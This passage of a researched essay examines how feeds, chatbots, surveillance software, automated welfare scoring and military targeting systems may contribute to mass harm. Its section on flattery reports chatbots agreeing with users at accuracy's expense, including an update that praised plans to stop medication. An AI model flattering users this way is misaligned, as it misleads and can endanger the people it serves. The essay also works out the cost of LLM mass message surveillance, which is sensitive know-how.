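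Some scholars doubt that radio mattered this much. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most described pressure from neighbours and local leaders rather than anything they had heard on the radio. Both findings can be true, since broadcasts may have persuaded the leaders who then pressed others to join. Even by Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, about 90 percent of participation would have happened without the station. The government, the army and the militias had already organised the killing, and the broadcasts told listeners whom to attack.

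Myanmar is the closest case involving a modern feed. In August 2017 the army began attacking Rohingya villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. In their 2018 report, they described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. They called the company's response slow and ineffective, but said the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed independent examination.

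Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that the company's ranking systems had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that it had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. According to an internal company document cited in the report, over 70 percent of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from the feature that suggests what to watch next. The document dates from 2020, after the massacres, so it shows that the system could spread such material but doesn't establish that it did so in 2017. In 2014 the company had only one moderator who spoke Burmese.

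Hatred of the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook, and the company did little for years despite warnings. No one knows how many deaths engagement ranking added. Nobody has compared similar townships with and without the ranked feed, as Yanagizawa-Drott did with radio reception. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that the army had as many as 700 people running fake accounts and pages, and they could have posted to a chronological feed too. Soldiers did much of the killing, under orders. The army had also driven more than 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and again in 1991–92, before Facebook existed.

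The causal evidence is better for smaller attacks. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts surged on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users. The difference disappeared during local internet failures and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain unless the posts helped to cause the attacks. In Russia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) found that the social network VK increased ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Neither study separates the effect of ranking from that of social media as a whole.

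### Changing the feed

Researchers have to change how a feed is ranked to isolate the effect of ranking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics do this around the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) enrolled about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave a random group of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language but more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. Their views on issues and their feelings about the opposing party did not change measurably.

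In an experiment with another 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) left the ranking in place but cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight attitudes they had planned to measure changed detectably. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Their study had about 35,000 participants, and the effect on polarisation was close to zero.

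These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a feed quickly turns ordinary users into extremists. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking that November to reduce untrustworthy news, so the normal feed was milder than usual for part of the study. This could have hidden some of the harm the feed does at other times.

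A later experiment did find a change in feelings. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered X feeds without the company's cooperation. It used a language model to find posts expressing hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic acts, then moved them up or down. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 campaign with 1,256 users. People who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with the change Americans normally undergo in about three years.

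The results differ partly because a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other political material, whereas the browser extension moved only the hostile posts. Still, 2 points out of 100 is a small change in feeling, and nobody knows whether it grows with longer exposure or levels off after the first week.

Turning off a ranking system may also not undo its effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned about 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after leaving it. Neither switch changed how much people disliked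 the other party.

### What a short experiment can miss

An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged. The participant still has the same friends, watches the same television and votes for politicians who learned to campaign on Facebook. If feed ranking harms politics by changing how parties and journalists behave, it also affects people whose feeds are switched to chronological order, so comparing them with other users won't reveal that harm.

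Averages can also hide rare effects. Suppose ranking makes one user in 10,000 ready to join a violent group. A trial with 23,000 people would contain about two of them, far too few to detect, but a platform with 200 million users would contain 20,000. Three months is also short compared with the ten years that many participants had already used the platform.

None of this is evidence that the hidden effects exist. The trial would look the same if nobody were driven to violence. Explaining away every null result in this way makes the claim impossible to test, so it needs support from evidence about whole societies.

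Evidence that social media feeds deepen political hostility is mixed. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how much people in 12 rich democracies disliked opposing parties over four decades. Dislike grew fastest in the United States but fell in six of the countries, including Britain and Germany, even though people there also took up social media. Feeds therefore can't be making voters more hostile everywhere, though they might still worsen divisions in countries with other problems.

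Leaving a platform doesn't always help, either. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid some Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed did, especially if they lived in places with little ethnic mixing. Facebook may have been one of the few places where people in those areas met members of other groups.

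### Chatbots that persuade

A chatbot may be better than a feed at changing people's minds, because it writes its own messages and can answer each objection, while a feed mostly selects what other people have written.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message by the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The version the researchers tuned hardest for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the argument to personal details added less than one point. Including many factual claims increased persuasion much more, but the most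 persuasive versions also made more false claims.

*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for one of the candidates. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 3,600 people in total, moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

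These effects are large compared with those of political advertising. But the participants had agreed to take part and finished the conversation, whereas a campaign must first get uninterested voters to start one. Opposing campaigns can also use the same models, and many of their effects would cancel out. Changing someone's mind about a tax or a candidate is also very different from making them hate people.

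Chatbots can also reduce extremism. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The opinion piece in the Miami Herald replies that researchers deliberately set up such chatbots to challenge their users, which is the opposite of what a company seeking engagement would build. This is a fair warning, but it is based on companies' incentives, not on measurements of how commercial chatbots affect political beliefs.

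### Flattery and dependence

A chatbot can also strengthen opinions people already have. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This makes models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In a study of 11 leading models, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model about a personal quarrel made people surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. But they trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

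In experiments with more than 3,000 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) similarly found that short conversations with a flattering chatbot made political views, on subjects such as gun control, more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect, but participants enjoyed it less. Companies are therefore tempted to make chatbots that flatter users, much as social networks are tempted to promote posts that draw replies.

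The evidence on longer use is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Li and colleagues, found that three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their interactions with others. In a four-week trial of chatbot use, Fang and colleagues found that the type of conversation they assigned had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. AI companions can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while.

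Companies can quickly correct a chatbot's flattery when users notice it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users told it, including plans to stop taking medication. People posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. Milder flattery that users enjoy would attract fewer complaints.

Li and colleagues explain why conversation might change people more than a feed does. Both services observe a person, infer something about them, adapt what they show, and then observe the response. In a conversation this loop could become tighter for four reasons:

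- The chatbot can write a new argument after each objection, while a feed has to find an existing post.
- Users state their fears and reasons outright, so the software has less to guess from clicks.
- Stored memories can carry an assumption, including a mistaken one, from one session to the next.
- One assistant may advise the same person on work, love and politics, and carry what it has inferred from one subject to another.

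Someone might ask a chatbot, week after week, whether an argument with relatives proves that people who vote the other way can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and harmless by itself, but over many sessions the chatbot could keep confirming the user's suspicion in whatever words the user has accepted before. A reviewer who checks the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues offer this tightening as a hypothesis and have not measured whether it makes chatbots more harmful than feeds. Part of it already looks doubtful for political persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details added little. The privacy of chatbot conversations also makes violence less likely, because a crowd forms when many people see the same call to action and know that others have seen it. People who grow more bitter in separate conversations have no meeting place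 or leader.

### One user in a thousand

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if conversations with it changed the political views of one user in a thousand, 1.2 million people would think differently. Changing that many people's views might count as a society-scale effect, but it is different from causing that many deaths.

The 1.2 million people would also live in many countries and hold many different views. A country with 60 million users would have 60,000 of them, and if half moved left and half moved right, the next election would come out the same. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million became willing to attack their opponents, and one in ten of those found a group to do it with, there would be 1,200 such people worldwide. Both fractions are guesses and may well be too high. By comparison, the Rwandan radio station led about 51,000 people to take part in the genocide, in a country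 of some seven million. That is roughly one resident in 140.

The calculation would give a different result if the changes were concentrated. Twelve thousand angry people in one capital city could storm a parliament. If a model pushed all its users in the same direction, far fewer people could decide an election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes. A changed election result would be a catastrophe only if the winner went on to do terrible things and nobody could remove them.

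### From hostility to organised violence

The weakest step in Chapman's route is the fifth, from hostile opinion to organised violence. Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with more than 8,000 Americans, using exercises that reliably made people dislike the other party less. The exercises did not reduce support for partisan violence or for undemocratic candidates. This weakens the case for expecting a feed that raises dislike by 2 points to raise support for violence as well.

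A civil war takes more than people who want violence. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) compared countries where civil wars began between 1945 and 1999 with countries that stayed at peace. Ethnic and religious divisions did little to predict where war broke out, while poverty, political instability and rough terrain were better predictors because they make it easier for rebels to recruit, hide and survive. A rich country with a working police force can therefore have a great deal of hatred without a civil war. The commentary *Engineered outrage* accordingly predicts chronic instability in established democracies, with threats against officials and sporadic attacks, and greater danger in fragile states.

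Where an army or militia is already prepared to kill, much of the fifth step is complete before social media has any influence. Ethiopia's war in Tigray, which began in November 2020, killed several hundred thousand people by some estimates. Amnesty International and relatives of victims accuse Facebook of spreading posts that encouraged ethnic killings. But the war began as a power struggle between the federal government and the region's ruling party, both of which had troops. The government also cut Tigray off from the internet for much of the war.

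In such a country, AI would most plausibly worsen an existing conflict, and the Rwandan estimate gives a rough idea of how much worse it might make one. If ranked feeds caused 10 percent of the deaths in a conflict, as the radio station may have done, the conflict would have to kill ten million people for the feeds to account for a million. A much larger share of the deaths would be attributable to a feed if it started a war that would not otherwise have happened, but no war so far has clearly started this way.

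Opinion can lead to mass harm more directly if it changes who governs. The state already has police, prisons, an army and officials who are used to obeying, so an elected leader does not have to persuade followers to arm and organise themselves.

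## Surveillance and automated decisions in the hands of a state

A government that turns against its own people needs some of them to open mail, follow suspects, keep files and make arrests, and any of them can take a bribe, warn a friend or refuse an order. AI matters to repression mainly because it can do part of this work, so a ruler depends on fewer people.

### The staff of a police state

Close surveillance once took a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators in 1988, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files. Together they made up about one in 57 of the country's 16 million residents. Most informers acted mainly from political conviction, according to a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008).

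The Stasi's officers and informants could not save the East German regime. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had plenty of files on the opposition, and armed police were waiting, but nobody gave the order to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Other police states operated with fewer staff. The Gestapo had roughly 7,000 employees in the late 1930s for more than 60 million Germans, and relied heavily on people who denounced their neighbours and colleagues.

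China has far fewer secret police per person than East Germany had. Political scientist Minxin Pei calculates that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match the Stasi's ratio (China Leadership Monitor, *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei*, 2024). China has only about 2 million uniformed police, and its main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat (2024).

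China has fewer secret police relative to its population than East Germany had, which Pei attributes mostly to organisation rather than to cameras and software. Communist Party committees coordinate the work, and universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the watching, mostly unpaid. Pei estimates from local yearbooks that 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population are informants, close to East Germany's 1.2 percent. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities still assign teams of five people to watch a single target.

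Pei concedes that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works. His evidence also largely predates the use of language models, which, unlike cameras, can analyze what people write.

### Work that software can take over

| Task | How the Stasi did it | What existing AI can do | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Informers, opened mail, hidden microphones | Record faces, number plates and phone locations all day | Searching homes, maintaining equipment |
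| Identifying people | Photographs and card files | Match a face in a crowd to an identity database | Stopping the person |
| Reading messages | Staff read letters | Read, translate and summarise almost any text | Checking what the software flags |
| Ranking suspects | Case officers used their judgment | Score a whole population | Setting the criteria |
| Choosing whom to punish | Officials decided case by case | Stop a payment or block a journey automatically | Arresting and guarding prisoners |

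AI saves a state the most labour on reading and the least on arrests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and make it harder to tell who is responsible for them, though it does not create them.

### The cost of reading one day's messages

Suppose a government wants to read every text message that its 60 million people send in one day. Developers charge for language models by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word.

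| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages per person | 50 |
| Average length | 15 words, or 20 tokens |
| Instructions to the model | 400 tokens for each batch of 200 messages |
| Messages flagged | 1 in 1,000, with a 50-token note on each |
| Price of the model | $0.05 per million tokens read, $0.40 per million written |
| Human reading speed | 250 words a minute |
| Human wage | $5 an hour |

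The number of messages comes from WhatsApp, which carried about 100 billion a day in 2020 for some 2 billion users. The prices are what OpenAI charged for its smallest GPT-5 model when it was released in August 2025. They are probably too high for late 2026, since the cost of a given level of performance has kept falling.

The 3 billion messages contain 60 billion tokens, and the instructions add 6 billion. Reading all 66 billion tokens costs $3,300. The model then writes notes on 3 million flagged messages for another $60, so the total is $3,360 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

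People would need 3 million hours to read the same messages, or 375,000 readers working eight hours each. They would cost $15 million a day, about 4,500 times as much as the model. They would make up 0.6 percent of the population, the same share of East Germans who worked full-time for the Stasi. Even if the model were 100 times as expensive, human readers would still cost about 45 times as much.

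The state would also need to get the messages. This is easy where a messaging company keeps readable copies and has to hand them over. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the police would need software on the phone of one or the other. Storing the data and analyzing calls and pictures would add to the cost. But the state would not need a foreign company's permission, because it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

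Errors are a bigger difficulty. Suppose that 1 message in 100,000 interests the police, and that the model catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Each day it would correctly flag 27,000 messages and wrongly flag about 3 million, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. At one minute per flag, checking them would take more than 6,000 officials. A stronger model could instead reread each flagged message along with the conversation around it. At 2,000 tokens per message and $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $30,000 a day.

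People who know that software reads everything will use code words or leave their phones at home. This makes the data worse, but it also helps the regime, because workers who are afraid to mention a strike in writing will find it hard to organise one.

### Language models already in use

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples of text for a censorship system built on a language model. The database was found unsecured on a server of the Chinese company Baidu. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from business owners. Users can evade older filters, which search for banned words, by writing in hints, but a language model can often recognise what a hint means. The leak didn't reveal which agency used the system or how well it worked.

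OpenAI has found people using its products for surveillance projects. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. According to the users' sales material, the tool sent reports of protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk". Such bans do little to stop a determined government, because it can use open-weight models instead. The monitoring tool appeared to run on one of these, Meta's Llama.

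Chatbots can also withhold information from users. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models political questions, and the Chinese models refused to answer far more often. A chatbot trained to refuse such questions withholds the answer from the start, unlike a censor who deletes an article after it appears.

Democracies use such tools too. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, aiming to handle "a million calls an hour", and had trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Microsoft then cut the unit off from some of its services. In the United States, Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas. In both cases, the people under surveillance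 could not vote in the elections of the country watching them.

AI suppliers sometimes resist state surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Such a refusal has less effect when a state can instead use open-weight models that are only a few months behind the leading closed ones.

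These reports are good evidence that states want to use language models for surveillance and censorship, but none estimates how many arrests would not have happened without them. The best-documented case of software contributing to mass detention is older and used simpler technology.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

In late 2016, China began a campaign against Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, some of whom it has detained. Police there use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and a security company reverse-engineered it.

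The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and electricity meters. Officials add more through the app, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. When the platform detects behaviour it classes as abnormal, such as using more electricity than usual or driving a car registered to someone else, it sends an official to investigate. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people as deserving special attention.

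Much of this appears to run on simple "if a, then b" rules, and Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used anything more advanced. The system also did not obviously save labour. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families since 2014, and the platform gave officials more checks to make.

Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 camp detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. The list gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detention in only about 10 percent of cases, and even those entries contained no allegation of violence. The police detained one woman, "Ms. T", because she had received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister.

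An official told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led the police to detain drunks, lazy people and people who had quarrelled with a neighbour. The official also said that colleagues who could not keep up with the checks began filling in the forms without investigating.

Data this poor would hinder a government looking for particular people, but a government can still use a list full of errors to frighten a whole population. The software also provides an official reason for each arrest. Human Rights Watch researcher Maya Wang called the system a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf".

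Mass detention of an ethnic group doesn't require computers. Stalin's police deported nearly 500,000 Chechens and Ingush in about a week in 1944, but they emptied the whole region. In Xinjiang, checkpoints linked to the surveillance platform let some people travel to work, confine others to their home district and send others to the police. Human Rights Watch notes that this gives the state control close to that of the Mao era while still allowing the movement of labour that a modern economy needs. The party leadership made the decision to detain people, and software probably made that decision less disruptive to the economy.

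### Face recognition and protest

Measuring whether police technology reduces protest is hard because places with more unrest tend to buy more of it. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology appear to cause unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police in China bought more face recognition software in the three months after protests than they otherwise would have.

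Beraja and colleagues got around the problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They identified the conditions in which protests were more common, then asked whether those conditions had a weaker effect in prefectures whose police already had more face recognition. Leaving out the control variables, their main estimate is roughly:

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

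Where the police had bought an average amount of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had bought one standard deviation more than average, the increase was 0.69 standard deviations, or a quarter less. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half.

Cameras without the software had no such effect. Neither did AI bought by other local government offices, which is evidence against the idea that well-run places simply have both more AI and fewer protests.

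The study has weaknesses. Its main estimate was only marginally significant in the simplest version, though it was firmer once the calculation adjusted for population. Its protest counts come from a database of news reports, and censors may have kept some protests out of the news. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't all treat alike.

The study also offers rare evidence that AI replaces some of the labour of repression. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer new staff, and a larger share of their recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs. After winning police contracts in places with recent unrest, companies wrote more software for both governments and shops, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Pei doubts that foreign buyers can copy China's degree of control, because it also depends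 on the Communist Party, which they can't import.

Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their result concerns the number of local protests, and China's government had survived for more than 60 years before it had this technology.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Automated decisions can hurt many people even when the state doesn't intend to repress them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with a trial in 2015, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

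The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat that average as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and she would receive a demand for money she didn't owe.

The calculation used division and subtraction, not AI. The harm came from removing the staff who used to check such mismatches with employers. The department had carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and under the new scheme it started that many in a week. Recipients now had the burden of proof and had to find payslips from years before. The scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from 433,000 people. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving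 debt notices.

A tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, few people heard of the ruling. The scheme ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. Refunds followed. A royal commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

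The Dutch affair lasted much longer and involved some machine learning. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up and families lost their homes. Social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, though some might have been removed anyway.

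In 2013 the Dutch tax office introduced an algorithm that scored childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. It treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes. The self-learning model adjusted its criteria as it processed more cases. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

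By then, however, the affair was nine years old. AI helped choose some of the victims, but the tax office ruined them by demanding full repayment for small errors, a policy backed by a strict reading of the law.

The number of victims is disputed. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as harmed, and had awarded them an average of about €40,400 each. But officials told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The ministry replied that it could not tell without reassessing every file. If the officials are right, at most about 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims.

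A lawyer for some of the parents, a few persistent members of parliament, and journalists at RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* brought the affair to light. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The highest administrative court, however, had upheld the harsh repayments until October 2019, and a parliamentary committee found in 2020 that the legislature, the courts and the tax office had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* quotes the committee's finding in a display on the affair.

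Courts are still dealing with the consequences. A ruling published on 25 November 2026 held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The budget for redress is approaching €12 billion.

Other governments score welfare claimants in similar ways. In Britain a model rates almost a million requests a year for advance benefit payments, and internal documents show consistent bias in its results, Computer Weekly reports. In Denmark, 90 percent of the cases that one fraud model opened turned out not to be fraud, according to an Amnesty report covered by Fortune (2024). An error rate that high can ruin people if a flag stops their income, but does limited damage if a flag only leads to a letter and a quick check.

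### Creating a tyranny or prolonging one

Existing AI is more likely to help a regime stay in power longer and control its people more closely than to bring a totalitarian regime to power. Surveillance software has not yet brought one to power anywhere, and doing so still takes a party, an army or an economic crisis.

AI surveillance could help a ruler prevent a mass protest by letting police arrest the organisers instead of confronting the crowd. Stopping the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig in 1989 would have taken thousands of armed men, any of whom might have refused to fire. Arresting 50 organisers the week before would take a few hundred officers at most, and few people would see it happen. If software can identify those 50 from their messages and movements, the ruler may not have to depend on soldiers being willing to shoot.

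Software can also help a ruler watch his own officials. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed about one in ten. The app in Xinjiang already scores officials on how well they complete their tasks and records their location when they file a report. But careful plotters would still talk in person, and whoever runs the surveillance system becomes another insider who could overthrow the ruler.

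Even a small change in a regime's chance of survival would matter. Suppose a dictatorship over 50 million people has a 3 percent chance of ending each year, so that on average it will last another 33 years. If AI lowers that chance to 2 percent, the average rises to 50 years, which adds more than 800 million person-years without political freedom. East Germany's entire history amounted to 640 million. The 2 and 3 percent figures are invented, and nobody has measured how AI affects the survival of regimes. But an effect of that size would be a society-scale catastrophe, and it would be almost impossible to notice from one year to the next.

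The effect could be smaller, or it might not last. Pei estimates that China's two main watch lists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population, and that an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1 percent into protest. Language models would reduce the work of reading, but they could not physically follow people. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money.

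*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because machines can't supply the loyalty and sacrifice that such states depend on, workers who lose their jobs to AI will turn against the government, and autonomous systems will escape its control. The argument about escape depends on abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Mass unemployment could in principle come from wider use of existing systems, but a regime could respond to angry citizens with more surveillance.

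Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance makes a permanent dictatorship more likely. They don't estimate how likely, and the evidence from China falls far short of showing that a regime could last forever.

Much stronger evidence shows that even free countries correct errors slowly. Australia took more than two years to act on a ruling that its method was wrong, and Dutch parents waited up to 15 years. In Xinjiang, administrative officials alone decide on detention, and detainees have no lawyer or trial. Ms. T had no equivalent of Australia's Federal Court, and her case became public only because someone leaked a spreadsheet.

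A country can also lose its checks on a surveillance system after building it. In 1940 the Netherlands had one of the most thorough population registers in Europe, which recorded religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and they murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the country, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians cite other reasons for the difference, but the register made hiding much harder. A democracy that now links its tax, travel, health and police data may have good laws on their use, but a later government can quickly repeal those laws.

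Such a government would still need people to carry out its orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse orders or let others overthrow it, and that automating their work would weaken this restraint. Existing AI can identify people for police to arrest, but it can't search a flat, guard a camp or hold a city. The restraint is weaker when carrying out an order only requires someone to approve a target on a screen.

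## Military AI and the start or spread of war

States already have the armies, weapons and plans for a war that could kill millions of people, whereas people driven by political hatred would first have to form an armed movement. Princeton University's *Plan A* simulation (2019) estimated that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would kill or injure more than 90 million people within hours. Even if AI did none of the fighting, it could help start such a war, or draw another country into one already under way, by giving a false report or bad advice.

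### From sensor to strike

An army goes through roughly five steps between noticing something and attacking it, and software can now do part of the work at each step.

| Step | What software does | What it adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects images, radar signals and intercepted calls | More data than people could watch | Old or false data goes unnoticed |
| Classification | Labels a vehicle as a launcher or a person as a militant | Thousands of labels a day | A school gets the label of a military building |
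| Recommendation | Ranks targets and suggests a response | Options within minutes | Reasons for waiting drop out |
| Approval | Shows an officer a target to accept or reject | Faster review | The officer accepts almost everything |
| Action | Guides a missile or drone | Accuracy, even when the enemy jams radio signals | Nobody can call the weapon back |

An error at one step becomes harder to see at the next. A model may estimate a 70 percent chance that a lorry carries a missile launcher. If the map then marks the lorry with a plain red symbol, the officer who has to approve the strike sees a target but not the 30 percent chance that the lorry carries no launcher.

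The officer can still reject the target, but automation bias makes this less likely. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it turned.

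People who know a little about AI may be the most likely to trust it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. Over-reliance was greatest among people with modest knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

Approval becomes a formality when an officer has no time, no independent information or no good reason to refuse. Officers usually have to explain a refusal but rarely have to explain agreeing with the computer. Software that proposes more targets can also increase the number of mistaken strikes, even if each strike is more likely to be correct. Suppose analysts choose 10 targets a day and get 10 percent of them wrong, which causes one mistaken strike a day. Software then proposes 100 targets a day and gets only 5 percent wrong, but hurried officers catch just one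 of the five errors, so four mistaken strikes a day go ahead.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Missile warning has a different problem, because real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without one. Over 10 million such days, the expected results are:

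| | Days | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 99 |
| No attack | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms are real, or just under 1 percent. Detecting every attack would barely change that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 days would make about half the alarms real.

A second sensor can also make an alarm much more reliable. If a radar with the same error rates gives an alarm on the same day, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 percent. If the same fault can cause a false alarm in both sensors, their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack.

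An alarm is also more believable during a crisis. If the daily chance of attack has risen to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm is about equally likely to be real or false, so a leader would be right to take it seriously.

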